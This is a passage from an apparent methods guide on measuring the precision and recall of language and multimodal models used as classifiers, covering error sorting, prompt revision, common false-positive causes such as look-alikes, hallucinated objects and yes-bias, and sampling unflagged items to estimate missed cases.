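- If it is incomplete or contradictory, the researchers clarify it.
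- If the case needs a rule that the definition doesn't imply, an expert on the subject has to decide.

Tai and Li read five to ten documents for each pattern of errors, and changed a category's definition only if the same fault in its wording recurred in most of them. This rule kept them from rewriting the definition of one category used for news reports about political violence in Pakistan. The model often missed attacks by government forces on civilians, but the human labels were inconsistent. People had given different labels to nearly identical reports of security forces destroying suspected militants' houses.

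### Why the model's stated reason isn't proof

Many prompts require the model to explain its label. An explanation such as "water covers the road" shows the reviewer where to look. But the model generates the explanation as text, just as it generates a confidence score, so it may not describe what produced the label. In this example, the model may have responded to a caption about heavy rain.

A model's explanations can also influence reviewers. In the text-only study *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), people who settled disagreements between annotators and models usually sided with the models, especially when the models gave detailed reasons. The models may often have been right, but reviewers should record their verdict before they see the explanation. Dunivin and colleagues had their reviewer judge each email from its content alone and use the model's reason only to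 find the relevant passage and sort the error. However, the reviewer could see the reason throughout, and Dunivin and colleagues acknowledge that this may have influenced the verdicts.

To find the cause of an error, researchers have to change something and see whether the error changes too. Sun and colleagues noticed that models gave much shorter answers, often with no working, when text was presented as a picture. When they added an instruction to the pictures telling the model to think step by step, Qwen3-VL-8B's score on a set of maths problems rose from 31% to 87%. They also asked two models to copy out text in a handwriting font. The models got only 1% to 6% of the words wrong, and those mistakes had no clear relation to wrong answers. Both results suggest that misreading is not the main cause, though Sun and colleagues say that other causes may contribute.

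Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, ran a similar test in a text-only study. They used "false positive" for a right answer reached by unsound reasoning, and sorted these answers into six kinds. In one kind, the model gave the answer without deriving it, which suggested that it had memorised the answer. To test this, they had the model give only a final answer. The right answer was among its 64 most likely candidates for 83% of these problems, compared with 63% for the other kinds. They still call memorisation only a likely contributor.

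### When sorting finds the problem

Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, found that most of their false positives were of one kind. Their text-only study tested whether a model trained on patients' records would reveal the patients' diagnoses. They gave the model details such as a patient's name and appointment date and had it write a clinical note. GPT-5 then judged whether the note disclosed a particular diagnosis, such as depression or HIV.

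A person who couldn't see GPT-5's verdicts labelled 300 of these notes. The person's labels contradicted 19 of GPT-5's 51 positive verdicts. GPT-5 had also quoted the words supporting each verdict and marked whether they named the diagnosis, a medication or a symptom, so the researchers could sort the verdicts by type of evidence.

| Evidence cited | Positive verdicts | Confirmed | Precision | 95% Wilson interval |
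|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms only | 18 | 3 | 17% | 6% to 39% |
| Diagnosis or medication | 33 | 29 | 88% | 73% to 95% |
| All | 51 | 32 | 63% | 49% to 75% |

Fifteen of the 19 false positives cited symptoms alone. The samples are small, but precision differs so much that the two intervals don't overlap.

Most of these errors came from the prompt, which instructed GPT-5 to return a positive verdict if the note attributed symptoms of the diagnosis to the patient. The human annotator counted a note as positive only if it asserted that the patient had the diagnosis. GPT-5 was largely following its instructions, so a better model with the same prompt might well have returned the same verdicts.

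Ronaghi and colleagues then had a person review every positive verdict that cited only symptoms. Of 1,084 such verdicts on generated notes, the reviewer changed 890 (82%) to negative and kept 18% as positive, close to the 17% in the sample. The reviewer knew what GPT-5 had decided, so the 18% is not fully independent evidence. GPT-5 had also labelled the patients' real records, where the reviewer changed 118 of 186 symptom-only verdicts (63%). Symptoms alone were therefore more reliable evidence in the real records than in the generated notes.

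The researchers also found a fault in the data pipeline. Failed requests to GPT-5 had created duplicate records, and 29 patients were listed as not having a diagnosis even though GPT-5 had cited evidence of it. Reviewers changed 24 of these labels to positive. Changing the prompt would not have corrected them.

### Choosing a fix

If the definition is at fault, the researcher can rewrite it. *Agile Deliberation* (2025) describes a system that shows people borderline images so that they can decide what their definition should cover, such as whether "chatting" includes two people using sign language. In the flood example, the researcher would have to decide whether the definition covers car parks and put the answer in both the prompt and the codebook.

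If the model keeps flagging something the definition leaves out, an explicit exclusion may help. *Are Multimodal Large Language Models Good Annotators for Image Tagging?* (2026) proposes replacing an ambiguous category name with a description and adding a sentence about what the name does not refer to. The flood prompt could include "do not flag rivers or canals". But the model might then also skip a street flooded by a river, and reviewing the new flagged set would not reveal the miss.

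Clarifying a definition can also lower recall. Tai and Li had a model classify statements about European Union summits, with a "descriptive" category for statements that gave nobody credit or blame. The original definition of that category conflicted with other guidance on statements about what Europe "must" or "should" do, and the model put too many statements in it. With the rewritten definition, precision on new statements rose from 0.58 to 0.62, but recall fell from 0.67 to 0.59.

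A researcher can raise the confidence threshold or drop a confidence level without writing a new prompt. In the flood example with two confidence levels, dropping the medium level raises precision from 85% to 95% but discards about 275 of the 1,700 flooded streets. This is a blunt fix if most errors are of one kind that the researcher could target directly.

Having the model check its flags a second time is more selective. Dunivin and colleagues had GPT-4o sort 3,149 emails in which members of the Apache Software Foundation, which supports open-source software, discussed whether projects were succeeding. They reviewed 60 flagged emails in each of six categories and found that the model mainly made two kinds of error: misapplying the category's definition, and flagging emails that debated a criterion without using it to judge a project. For the four weakest categories, they sent each flagged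 email back to GPT-4o with its original reason and a description of both errors, and asked it to confirm or reject the flag. Their published rates imply the following counts.

| Category | Precision before | Precision after | Correct flags lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of mentoring | 28 of 60 (47%) | 21 of 26 (81%) | 7 of 28 |
| Technical merit and market | 32 of 60 (53%) | 30 of 37 (81%) | 2 of 32 |
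| Fit with Apache's culture | 44 of 60 (73%) | 41 of 45 (91%) | 3 of 44 |
| Compliance with policy | 48 of 60 (80%) | 48 of 53 (91%) | 0 of 48 |

The second pass removed many errors, but in the mentoring category it also rejected a quarter of the correct flags. A pass that checks only flagged items cannot recover missed cases, so recall stays the same or falls. Dunivin and colleagues therefore suggest writing the first prompt to flag generously and using the second pass to remove the false positives.

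Using a different model for the second pass can introduce new mistakes. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), a text-only study, used a keyword search to attribute 187 of 1,995 false alarms to gaps or biases in the checking model's knowledge. Most of the 187 were claims that some feature or tool did not exist. Nobody checked the sorting by hand, so the count is rough.

### Testing the revised classifier

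A classifier needs a fresh sample whenever its prompt is rewritten. Removing the known false positives from the old sample and recalculating precision isn't enough, because the new prompt will probably do better on those items than on others. It may also flag images that the old prompt did not. In the text-only study *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026), a revision reduced one type of error from seven cases to one in a set of ten documents but also introduced new false positives.

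Tai and Li measured how much testing on the original documents can overstate the benefit of a revision. They rewrote two definitions in the political violence set and compared macro-F1, the average score across all 12 categories. It rose by 0.032 on the documents they had used to find the faults, but by only 0.003 on new ones. Testing on the original documents can also understate the harm a revision does. In the summit statements, recall for the "descriptive" category fell by only 2 points on the original documents, compared with 8 on the new ones.

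For the floods, the researcher should draw a new random sample from the revised flagged set, leaving out images that shaped the new prompt, and have reviewers judge it under the same conditions as before. If the codebook has also changed, the new rules may account for some of the difference in precision. Reviewers can separate the two effects by judging samples from each prompt's flagged set under the new codebook.

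Even then, a modest improvement is hard to confirm. The researcher would need to review about 680 flagged images from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in precision from 85% to 90%. Running both versions on the same new images requires fewer reviews. Tai and Li give a rough planning rule of 8/p items, where p is the share of items affected by the error. Wet roads made up 3% of the reviewed flood images, so about 270 newly reviewed images from the old flagged set would be enough if the revision corrected every such error and caused no others. This comparison can't detect false positives that only the new version flags, so it supplements the fresh sample.

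Dunivin and colleagues drew 150 new emails at random for their final test, but only about seven were flagged for mentoring. They therefore added flagged emails they had already reviewed, apparently including those they had used to design the second pass, so their final scores may be somewhat too high. A new sample drawn only from flagged emails would have avoided this problem.

The fresh sample still won't show which true cases the revision has lost. With little extra work, the researcher can partly check for these losses by running the new version on the 170 images that reviewers confirmed as floods. If it flags only 153 of them, it has lost about 10% of the flooded streets that the old version found. The new version may also flag floods that the old one missed, and the total recall of both versions remains unknown.

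The test should also use the model that will label the collection. Tai and Li wrote one revision to suit Gemma, an open-weight model from Google, and it raised Gemma's F1 score for the category by 0.044. The same wording lowered the score of Llama, Meta's open-weight model, by 0.029.

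## The false positives that multimodal models produce

The canals and wet roads in the flood example are invented, but multimodal models make similar mistakes with real pictures, and several research teams have measured how often. Most of these teams asked models yes/no questions about images chosen to be difficult. The models' error rates on these images show which pictures cause trouble and whether a remedy helps. They are usually too high to use as forecasts for an ordinary collection, because fewer of its images are so misleading.

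### Look-alikes

Some false positives closely resemble the target. *OpenVeil* (Yang and Hostens, 2026) gives an example from two Dutch dairy farms. The researchers wanted to publish videos of calves and had to hide the people in them. To get training labels, they had agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 mark the people in 3,004 frames. Two agents labelled each frame independently, a third settled their disagreements, and one of the researchers then checked the results. In a random sample of 200 frames with people, 17 of the 271 marked boxes were wrong, a precision of about 94%. Most of the 17 contained boots next to a pen.

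These cameras often show only a worker's boots. In a set of difficult frames from the same farms, only the lower body was visible for 42 of 145 people. Boots are therefore usually a good sign of a person, but they mislead the model when nobody is wearing them. The first two agents agreed on 98.6% of the candidate boxes, but only about 3% of those boxes were people, so the high agreement is weak evidence that the agents judged boots correctly.

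For the finished tool, Yang and Hostens used two models that are not MLLMs. The first, a detector that draws boxes around whatever a text prompt names, proposes possible people. Its prompt also names cows and calves, so it has another label for animal-shaped objects. The second model, trained on the corrected labels, accepts or rejects each box. When they allowed wrong boxes in at most 3.3% of frames, the detector alone covered 71 of 172 people, while the two models together covered all 172. The gap is large, even considering that the test favours the combination because the reviewer drew the test labels while checking its proposals.

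A team that has reviewed its flagged items already has labelled look-alikes and could train a similar second model on them. The team may need many more examples than one review provides, since Yang and Hostens trained their model on 1,444 boxes with people and about 49,000 without.

Some false positives occur when only a surface in the image resembles the target category. *When Visual Signals Mislead* (2026) reports a test in which models had to say whether objects had attributes, such as a colour or a material, that they lacked. The test separated two possible causes of a wrong "yes", the model's tendency to give that answer without a real image and the effect of the image itself. The image explained individual errors better. The tendency helped to predict false positives about colours, but not about materials. If wet roads in the flood example work like materials, the model answers yes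 because of the shine, and a longer definition of flooding may not help much.

Models can also produce false positives when a whole picture resembles a familiar one. *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer* (2026) tested models on pictures of well-known optical illusions, including some altered so that the illusion no longer held. The models tended to answer as if it still did. They were right about nearly all the unaltered pictures, so a test with only those would have made them look excellent, but they did much worse than chance on the altered ones.

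### Objects that belong in the scene but aren't there

When a model reports something that its input doesn't contain, researchers call it a hallucination. POPE, introduced in 2023, is a standard test for hallucinations about images. According to *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025), it uses 500 photographs from COCO, a collection with 80 object categories, and asks whether a particular object is in each one. For half of the questions, the right answer is yes. The other half name an absent object, chosen in one of three ways: at random, from the most common objects in the collection, or from the objects that most often appear alongside those in the photograph.

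The false positive rate depends heavily on which absent object a question asks about. According to COCO's labels, InternVL2.5-26B, an open-weight model, wrongly answered yes to 60 of 1,500 questions (4%) about random objects, 229 (15%) about common objects and 361 (24%) about objects that often appear with those in the photograph. Some of these answers were right, because the labels contain mistakes. After Neuhaus and Hein relabelled the photographs, the gap narrowed but remained large, with a false positive rate of 7% for random objects and an average of about 18% for the other two sets.

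These false positives likely occur because models learn which things appear together. *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026) gives the example of a picture of a baseball game that shows a bat and a belt but no baseball cap. The models it tested were accurate about objects that were present and about random absent ones, such as a statue, but less accurate about absent objects that fit the scene, such as the cap. A researcher who wants to find weapons at protests could therefore check whether the false positives are mostly pictures of riot police.

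Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*, searched for such associations in a web collection of billions of images. They started with written descriptions or generated images of scenes likely to mislead a model about a given object. They adjusted the generated images until the model said the object was present but a separate object detector did not find it. They then searched for similar real images and kept those that had the same effect. To see whether the mistake recurred, they looked for more images similar to the ones they had kept.

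The search found more than 19,000 clusters of misleading images across three models and 380 kinds of object. One model detected a water cannon in pictures of fireboats, which often carry one, and a ptarmigan in pictures of the mountainsides where this bird lives. Other clusters are harder to explain. The same model detected a leopard in pictures of beads, perhaps because some beads have a leopard pattern, and another model detected a dam in pictures of cartoon frogs and orange leaves.

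People then selected 1,341 of the images, confirmed that the object was absent, and used them to test four further models. GPT-4o-mini wrongly answered yes for 23%, and three open-weight models for 40% to 59%. Those three had been wrong on only 3% to 5% of POPE's questions about absent objects. The new images were exceptionally hard, since two other models had already got all of them wrong. Still, the results show that a model can do well on a standard test and fail repeatedly on one kind of picture.

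After finding a false positive, reviewers can borrow the last step of the search by looking up the most similar images in their own collection and counting how many the model flagged. The count helps them decide whether to fix the problem, since a cluster of 80 mistakes is worth fixing even though an isolated one may not be.

Newer models still make these mistakes. In *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3-VL-8B hallucinated in 14.0% of its answers about whether an object was present, compared with 9.5% for the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The rates appear to come from only about 200 questions, so the difference could be due to chance. Over the whole benchmark, GPT-5.2 also hallucinated more often than GPT-5 and GPT-5.1.

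### A tendency to answer yes

Some models answer yes too often whatever the question. Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, measured this "yes-bias" with pairs of nearly identical questions or images, where the right answer is yes for one and no for the other. On three of their six benchmarks, LLaVA-1.5, an open-weight model from 2023, answered yes more than 90% of the time, although yes was the right answer only about half the time.

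An earlier explanation for why models answer yes too often is that most questions in their training data have the answer yes. Chan and colleagues found another contributing cause in the model's attention weights, which control how much each part of the input affects the answer. Much of the weight goes to the fixed text before the image, and that text contains nothing specific to the question. When they moved that weight to the image and the question in the last quarter of the model's layers, the model answered yes less often. On one benchmark, the share of pairs with both answers right more than doubled. Moving the weight to the question alone worked better than moving it to the image alone, so the problem was not simply that the model ignored the image.

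A method that reduces yes-bias can also remove correct answers. *CAST* (2026), which also adjusts attention inside the model, reports these results for LLaVA-1.5 on POPE's questions about common objects.

| | Correct "yes", of 1,500 | Wrong "yes", of 1,500 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1,360 | 274 | 83% |
| Adjusted model | 1,277 | 120 | 91% |

The adjustment removed more than half of the false positives and 6% of the true positives. Precision looks high in both rows because half of the questions are about objects that are present. The adjusted model still wrongly answered yes to 8% of the questions about absent objects. At that rate, the 98,000 images without a flooded street in the flood example would produce about 7,800 false positives, nearly four times the number of images that show one.

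Not every model is biased toward answering yes. Among the 17 models that Neuhaus and Hein tested, the share of yes answers on the original questions ranged from 40% to 58%, and the correct share was 50%. Adjusting attention requires access to a model's internals, so researchers can't do it with models they can use only through a provider.

### Category names read in another sense

A model can identify an object correctly and still flag it by mistake because the category's name has another meaning. *Are Multimodal Large Language Models Good Annotators for Image Tagging?* attributes many false positives to this problem and describes three ways a name can fail to match the intended concept.

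| Mismatch | Example | Intended meaning | What the model may also flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| The name has several senses | "orange", "apple" | The fruit | The colour, the technology brand |
| The name covers too much | "tie" | A necktie | Anything tied in a knot |
| The name is too vague | "mask", "marker" | A face mask, a marker pen | Other kinds of mask or marker |

The study's remedy has two stages. In the first, the model receives a list of categories and names those it sees. This is fast but produces many false positives. The model writes its answer one word at a time, so a label it has already written can lead it to add another that often appears with it. In one street scene, for example, it listed a bus that wasn't there. The researchers reduced this problem by splitting the list into groups of categories that often appear together. They hadn't expected this benefit, and suggest that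 the categories within a group compete, so that the model names only those with strong visual evidence.

In the second stage, the model answers a separate yes/no question about each category it named. GPT-4o clarified the names used in these questions by supplying a broader class for each category ("an apple is a type of fruit"), up to five similar-looking categories that the name does not refer to, and short phrases to replace ambiguous names.

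The researchers tested the method on COCO and on Objects365, which has many rarer and vaguer categories. The results below are for Qwen3-VL-8B. The last column is calculated from the precision and recall.

| Collection | Method | Precision | Recall | False positives per 1,000 true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | One list | 66% | 95% | 496 |
| COCO | Yes/no question for every category | 76% | 92% | 293 |
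| COCO | Two stages | 84% | 89% | 170 |
| Objects365 | One list | 40% | 85% | 1,308 |
| Objects365 | Yes/no question for every category | 46% | 80% | 951 |
| Objects365 | Two stages | 63% | 71% | 409 |

On Objects365, the two-stage method removed more than half of the false positives left by the yes/no questions, but it also lost about 90 of every 1,000 true labels. It took a tenth of the computing time because the first stage had already excluded most categories. The true precision may be higher than the table shows. For some categories, classifiers trained on the model's labels did better than those trained on human labels, which the researchers attribute to mistakes in the human labels.

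### Words that outweigh the picture

A single word in the title, caption or speech of a social media post can trigger a false positive. Besides the "grass dealer" video, Levi and colleagues describe a Japanese video about caffeine addiction. All six models placed it in the category for drugs, alcohol and tobacco, apparently because of the word "addiction". The Gemini models also labelled adult content about sex toys as children's content, probably because of the word "toys".

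These are single examples, and Levi and colleagues don't report how many errors of this kind there were. In the drugs category, the models' precision and recall imply about 14 false positives for GPT-4o and 49 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, among 259 harmless videos, so wording can explain at most that many. The models did worse on videos in languages other than English, so the caffeine error may be partly a failure to understand Japanese.

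A researcher can test whether the text caused an error by changing the text and keeping the picture the same. *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (2026) describes an experiment in which models receive a picture with a true description, a false description or no description. In one case, the picture shows an aurora over the Eiffel Tower, and the false description is of an Arctic landscape. When there is a description, the prompt includes an instruction to prioritize the visual evidence if the picture and description conflict.

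A researcher can investigate a flagged post by running the classifier on it again without the caption. If the flag disappears, the caption probably caused it. If the flag remains, the researcher should look for the cause in the picture or the definition. Even if removing the text removes the flag, the final classifier should still use text that contains evidence the picture lacks.

### Topic mistaken for stance

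Many categories depend on the attitude a post expresses as well as its subject. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, measured how often models confuse the two. Their study used only the text of German comments from the TikTok accounts of six political parties, and neither the models nor the human annotators saw the videos. The task was to find hostility towards immigrants, as distinct from criticism of immigration policy.

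The researchers tried two prompts with GPT-5.2. One asked for the verdict directly. The other asked whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and then whether it portrayed these groups negatively. With the second prompt, the model flagged a comment only if both answers were yes. The researchers also sorted the comments into 22 topics and, for each topic, compared the share the model flagged with the share people had marked as hostile. The figures below give the difference in percentage points, and a positive figure means the model flagged more.

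| Topic | One question | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare and economic competition | +28.7 | +0.7 |
| Rejection of immigrants | +31.8 | 0.0 |
| Islam | +21.1 | −2.6 |
| Hostility towards a particular person | +22.5 | +2.8 |
| Violent crime and public safety | +21.2 | +4.5 |
| Border control | +45.1 | +49.0 |

When asked a single question, GPT-5.2 seems to have treated immigration words in a negative comment as hostility. Asking two separate questions corrected this for most topics, but not for border control. An angry demand for stricter border checks mentions immigration and sounds negative, even if it isn't directed at immigrants. Qwen3.5, an open-weight model, had the same problem. With two questions, it overflagged border-control comments by 55 points, and by 63 when the researchers switched off its reasoning. It also still overflagged welfare comments by 16 points, although the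 same prompt had corrected GPT-5.2 on that topic.

Precision was low with both prompts. In a sample of 5,000 comments, people confirmed 49% of the positives from the one-question prompt and 61% of those from the two-question prompt. The researchers had used the one-question labels to choose the sample, so the 61% may not hold for the whole collection. People also disagreed with one another, mostly about whether a comment was negative towards immigrants, so some of the apparent false positives are disputed cases. The border-control comments had a negligible effect on the study's overall scores, but a researcher studying debates about borders would get badly misleading results.

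Some flags on fictional violence are correct under a broad definition. All the models that Levi and colleagues tested placed a video about Dexter, a fictional serial killer, in the category for death, injury and military conflict. The first human reviewer had left it out, but a senior reviewer decided that it belonged there. An advertiser may well want to avoid fictional killings too, but a researcher who wants to count only real violence has to ask a narrower question.

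### What a better prompt can fix

Rewriting the prompt works best when its wording causes the errors. Using clear category names and asking about topic and stance separately take little effort, and both reduced errors. But clearer names accounted for only a small part of the improvement in the image-tagging study. On Objects365, the full method's F1 score was 8.9 points higher than that of plain yes/no questions. Clearer names contributed 1.6 of those points, and the rest came from the two stages and the grouping of categories. A team with a vague category should still clarify it, since the 1.6-point average includes many names that were already clear.

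Rewording the question reduces false positives much less when a model wrongly associates an object with a scene. Augustin and colleagues tried 11 versions of their question on the three models they had used to find the misleading images. Two of the models still answered yes 82% and 79% of the time on average. The third, PaliGemma, answered yes 72% of the time on average, but only 31% of the time with one version that was close to a question from its training. That is a large improvement, but researchers rarely know which questions a model's developers used in training.

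Further training helped more consistently. When Augustin and colleagues trained PaliGemma on misleading images and images that did contain the objects, its accuracy on their difficult test rose from 56% to 68%. It became better both at recognising objects that were present and at telling when they were absent, while its accuracy on POPE fell by less than one point. Most teams that use a provider's model can't retrain it this way, but they can put a small trained classifier after it, as in the calf videos.

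Switching models may also help, although a larger model is not reliably better. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL was wrong on 19% of the images that had misled other models, and the 72-billion-parameter version on 18%. The image encoder, the part of a model that processes images, seems to matter more. In otherwise identical models, one encoder led to errors on 60% of these images and another on 43%, but the second also recognised fewer of the objects that were present (77% compared with 83%).

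Strong models can differ widely on unusual images. *CDH-Bench* (2026) tests whether models follow the picture when it contradicts common sense. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered 90% of the yes/no questions about such pictures, and GPT-5.4 answered 64%. GPT-5.4 did better on ordinary pictures, 93% to 88%. To choose a model, a team can test a few candidates on items its reviewers have already confirmed or rejected, then measure the chosen model's precision on a new sample.

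Correcting other errors requires more context. In Levi and colleagues' category of death, injury and military conflict, adding the video to the text raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's F1 score from 0.79 to 0.91. In the drugs category the score rose only from 0.90 to 0.91, so extra input does not guarantee that a model will stop misreading words. Reviewers may also lack context. Hakimi and colleagues acknowledge that some TikTok comments make full sense only alongside the video they respond to, which their data did not include. Without the video, neither a new prompt nor a more careful annotator can settle the labels of those comments.

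## What reviewing flagged items cannot show: the missed cases

In the flood example, reviewers confirmed 170 of the 200 flagged images they checked, so about 1,700 of the 2,000 flagged images show a flooded street. To calculate recall, the researcher also needs to know how many of the 98,000 unflagged images show one. Reviewing flagged images gives no information about that number.

| Flooded streets among the unflagged images | Precision | Recall |
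|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% | 100% |
| 189 | 85% | 90% |
| 1,700 | 85% | 50% |
| 15,300 | 85% | 10% |

The flagged set would be identical in all four cases, so reviewers would reach the same result. Only the size of the collection limits how low recall could be. If every unflagged image showed a flooded street, recall would be 1,700 out of 99,700, or 1.7%. So a precision of 85% is compatible with any recall from 1.7% to 100%, and reviewing more flagged images doesn't narrow that range.

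Real classifiers also differ in this way. In Saffari and Pierri's TikTok test, adding frames changed GPT-4o-mini's recall far more than its precision.

### Partial verification in medicine

Researchers who evaluate medical tests have the same problem. Patients with suspicious scans usually get a biopsy, which shows whether they have the disease, but patients with clear scans usually don't, because a biopsy is invasive and probably unnecessary. The researchers therefore know whether the scan was right for most of the positives but few of the negatives. Statisticians call this partial verification, and Begg and Greenes published a standard correction for it in 1983.

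The flood example shows why a correction is necessary. Suppose reviewers check 500 random unflagged images in addition to the 200 flagged ones, and find two flooded streets that the model missed. The model flagged 170 of the 172 flooded streets they have seen, so recall appears to be 99%. That estimate is far too high because they checked one in ten of the flagged images but only one in 196 of the unflagged ones.

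The correction estimates the share of true cases separately for flagged and unflagged items, then scales each share up to the full group:

recall = F × p / ( F × p + U × o )

Here F is the number of flagged items, p is precision, U is the number of unflagged items and o is the omission rate. With 2,000 flagged images at 85% precision and 98,000 unflagged images at a 0.4% omission rate, the model found 1,700 images of flooded streets and missed about 392. Recall is 1,700 / 2,092, or about 81%.

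The correction is valid only if, within each group, the choice of items to check has nothing to do with whether they are true cases. Begg and Greenes relax this condition slightly. If doctors order more biopsies for patients with symptoms, for example, researchers can do the calculation separately for patients with and without symptoms. In a study of images, researchers can meet the condition by drawing the unflagged items at random. If they instead picked items that look wet, recall would appear too low. If nobody checks any unflagged items, the formula has no value for o and can't be used.

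### The Bluesky audit

Singh and colleagues audited Bluesky's moderation service, which combines automation with human moderators. They used the 1,000 labelled posts to measure precision and the 1,000 random posts to measure recall. Two of the researchers judged every post, agreeing on 91% of them (kappa 0.80), and a third settled disagreements.

The service's precision was 83.7%, but it had labelled only six of the 27 harmful posts in the random sample, a recall of 22%. With so few harmful posts, the 95% Wilson interval for recall runs from 11% to 41%. Estimating recall to within 5 percentage points would require about 266 harmful posts, and the researchers would have to read nearly 10,000 random posts to find them.

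To see which labels were automated, the researchers measured how long after a post each label appeared. Half of the pornography labels appeared within 5.5 seconds, which suggests that software applied them. The median for rudeness labels was 8.4 days, which suggests human moderators. Bluesky's transparency report is largely consistent with this division. The two kinds of label had very different recall.

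| Labels | Precision in the labelled sample | Harmful posts in the random sample | Labelled by the service | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly automated (such as pornography and self-harm) | 90.3% of 555 | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| Mostly manual (such as threats and rudeness) | 75.5% of 445 | 17 | 0 | 0% |

These figures are even less certain than the overall one. The interval for the automated labels runs from 31% to 83%, and the manual labels found none of 17, which is compatible with a recall of up to 16%. Still, the manual labels show how little one can infer about recall from precision. When the service labelled a post as a threat, the researchers agreed 89% of the time that it was harmful. But moderators mostly see posts that users report, so they may never see a harmful post that nobody reports.

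The gap between precision and recall is probably larger than in the headline figures. Pornography accounts for about 70% of the harm labels applied on the platform, but only a ninth of the sample, which was spread evenly across the nine labels. All 111 sampled posts labeled as pornography were harmful. Weighting each label's precision by how often the service uses it gives an overall precision of roughly 95%.

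Errors by the annotators could change the recall figure considerably. If they wrongly judged 1% of the harmless posts to be harmful, about 10 of the 27 would be mistakes, and recall would be 6 out of 17, or 35%. They also saw replies without the surrounding conversation, so they may have missed some harmful ones, which would make measured recall too high.

Late labels may also cause errors. A quarter of the labels for intolerance appeared at least 47 days after the post. Singh and colleagues collected the labels issued during 2025, so a December post labeled in February may count as missed.

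### Sampling the unflagged items

A researcher who has reviewed the flagged items can estimate recall by drawing a second random sample from the unflagged items. In the flood example, finding two flooded streets among 500 unflagged images gave an estimated recall of 81%. The exact 95% interval for the omission rate runs from about 0.05% to 1.4%, or roughly 47 to 1,410 missed flooded streets, so recall could be anywhere from about 55% to 97%.

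Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the two missed cases. The estimate would be 90% if reviewers had found one and 74% if they had found three. Uncertainty about precision matters much less, because it changes the number of correctly flagged images by only about 100 in either direction.

Reviewers may find no missed cases in a sample even when some exist. If they find none in n items, the rule of three approximates the upper limit of the 95% range as 3/n. For 500 images this is 0.6%, so there could still be about 588 missed flooded streets among the 98,000, and recall could be as low as 74%.

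Narrowing the interval requires checking many more images. If reviewers checked 5,000 unflagged images, ten times as many, and found 20 flooded streets, the estimate would still be 81%, with an interval from about 74% to 88%. Nearly all of the images they checked would show something else.

The number of missed cases depends on the size of the unflagged set as well as the omission rate. If the model had found the same 1,700 flooded streets but left 980,000 images unflagged, an omission rate of 0.4% would mean 3,920 missed cases and a recall of 30%. Checking a small sample of a large unflagged set therefore does little to rule out many missed cases. In the study of sexualised images made with Grok, Fontana and colleagues had people label 100 unflagged conversations. Even if none of those 100 had belonged to the category, about 1,400 missed cases could remain among the 47,398 unflagged conversations,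 nearly as many as the 1,526 confirmed by the full review of flagged conversations.

Reviewers' mistakes also have a large effect on estimates from such samples. A reviewer who wrongly sees a flooded street in one of 500 images would raise the estimate of missed cases by 196. A reviewer who has seen hundreds of pets and meals in a row may also overlook the one flooded street, as people often do in visual searches for rare targets. A second person should therefore check every apparent missed case, and images of known flooded streets can be mixed in to measure how many the reviewers overlook.

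Items that the model refused to label need their own sample. If the researcher leaves them out, the recall estimate covers only the items the model labeled.

### Sampling near the threshold

Missed cases are often easier to find among items that the model almost flagged. Suppose the model scores each image from 0 to 100, and the researcher flags those that score 60 or more. Reviewers then check 250 images that scored from 40 to 59 and 250 that scored lower.

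| Score | Unflagged images | Reviewed | Flooded streets found | Images each review represents | Estimated missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 59 | 3,000 | 250 | 25 | 12 | 300 |
| Below 40 | 95,000 | 250 | 1 | 380 | 380 |
| All | 98,000 | 500 | 26 | | 680 |

Weighting each stratum by its size gives an estimate of 680 missed cases and a recall of 71%. Without the weights, the rate would be 26 out of 500, or 5.2%, which implies about 5,100 missed cases, and recall would appear to be only 25%.

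The single low-scoring case adds more to the estimate than the other 25 together. Its interval is also very wide, since one case in 250 is compatible with anything from about 10 to 2,100 missed flooded streets among the 95,000. Reviewing images near the threshold provides many examples to study but doesn't reduce the uncertainty about the rest. To estimate recall, most of the reviews should usually go to the larger stratum, unless the missed cases are heavily concentrated near the threshold.

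Singh and colleagues used a targeted search to find out why Bluesky's automated labels missed harmful posts. They started with 336 posts that each had an automated label and a single image. For each one, they searched 40 million random posts for the most similar image post without a label. They then ran the 336 unlabelled posts through a reconstruction of Bluesky's automated system, which flagged 47. Two people read the other 289 and judged 36 harmful.

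These 36 missed cases are nine times as many as the four found in the random sample for automated labels, and they came from fewer than a third as many posts. In 22 of them, the image classifier had detected something relevant, but its score was below the threshold. The other 14 had high scores only for features that Bluesky's rules don't cover, such as cleavage. Lowering the thresholds could catch some of the 22, but catching the other 14 would require new rules.

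The search shows what kinds of post the system misses, but not what share of harmful posts it misses. Singh and colleagues treat the 36 missed posts, 10.7% of the 336 similar posts, as a lower bound on how much recall the automated labels lose. But recall is a share of harmful posts, and the 336 are mostly harmless posts chosen because they resemble harmful ones. To estimate the share missed, they would need to know how likely the search was to select each missed post.

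Researchers can use a similar method when a model answers only yes or no. They can sort the unflagged items by how closely they resemble confirmed cases, divide them into strata, and draw a random sample from each. The weights then work as they do with scores.

### Omission rates mistaken for recall

Some researchers do check unflagged items but draw the wrong conclusion from the result. *MELON* reports that 97 of 100 unflagged videos were free of errors and cites this as evidence of high recall.

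The study reports enough to estimate recall, which the 97% does not measure. Gemini flagged 617 of the 3,600 videos for inaccurate descriptions, and at least two of three reviewers voted to change or remove 493 of those descriptions. If 3% of the other 2,983 videos also have errors, Gemini missed about 89, and its recall is 493 out of 582, or about 85%. The interval for three errors in 100 runs from 0.6% to 8.5%, so Gemini may have missed about 18 to 254 videos, and recall could be between 66% and 96%.

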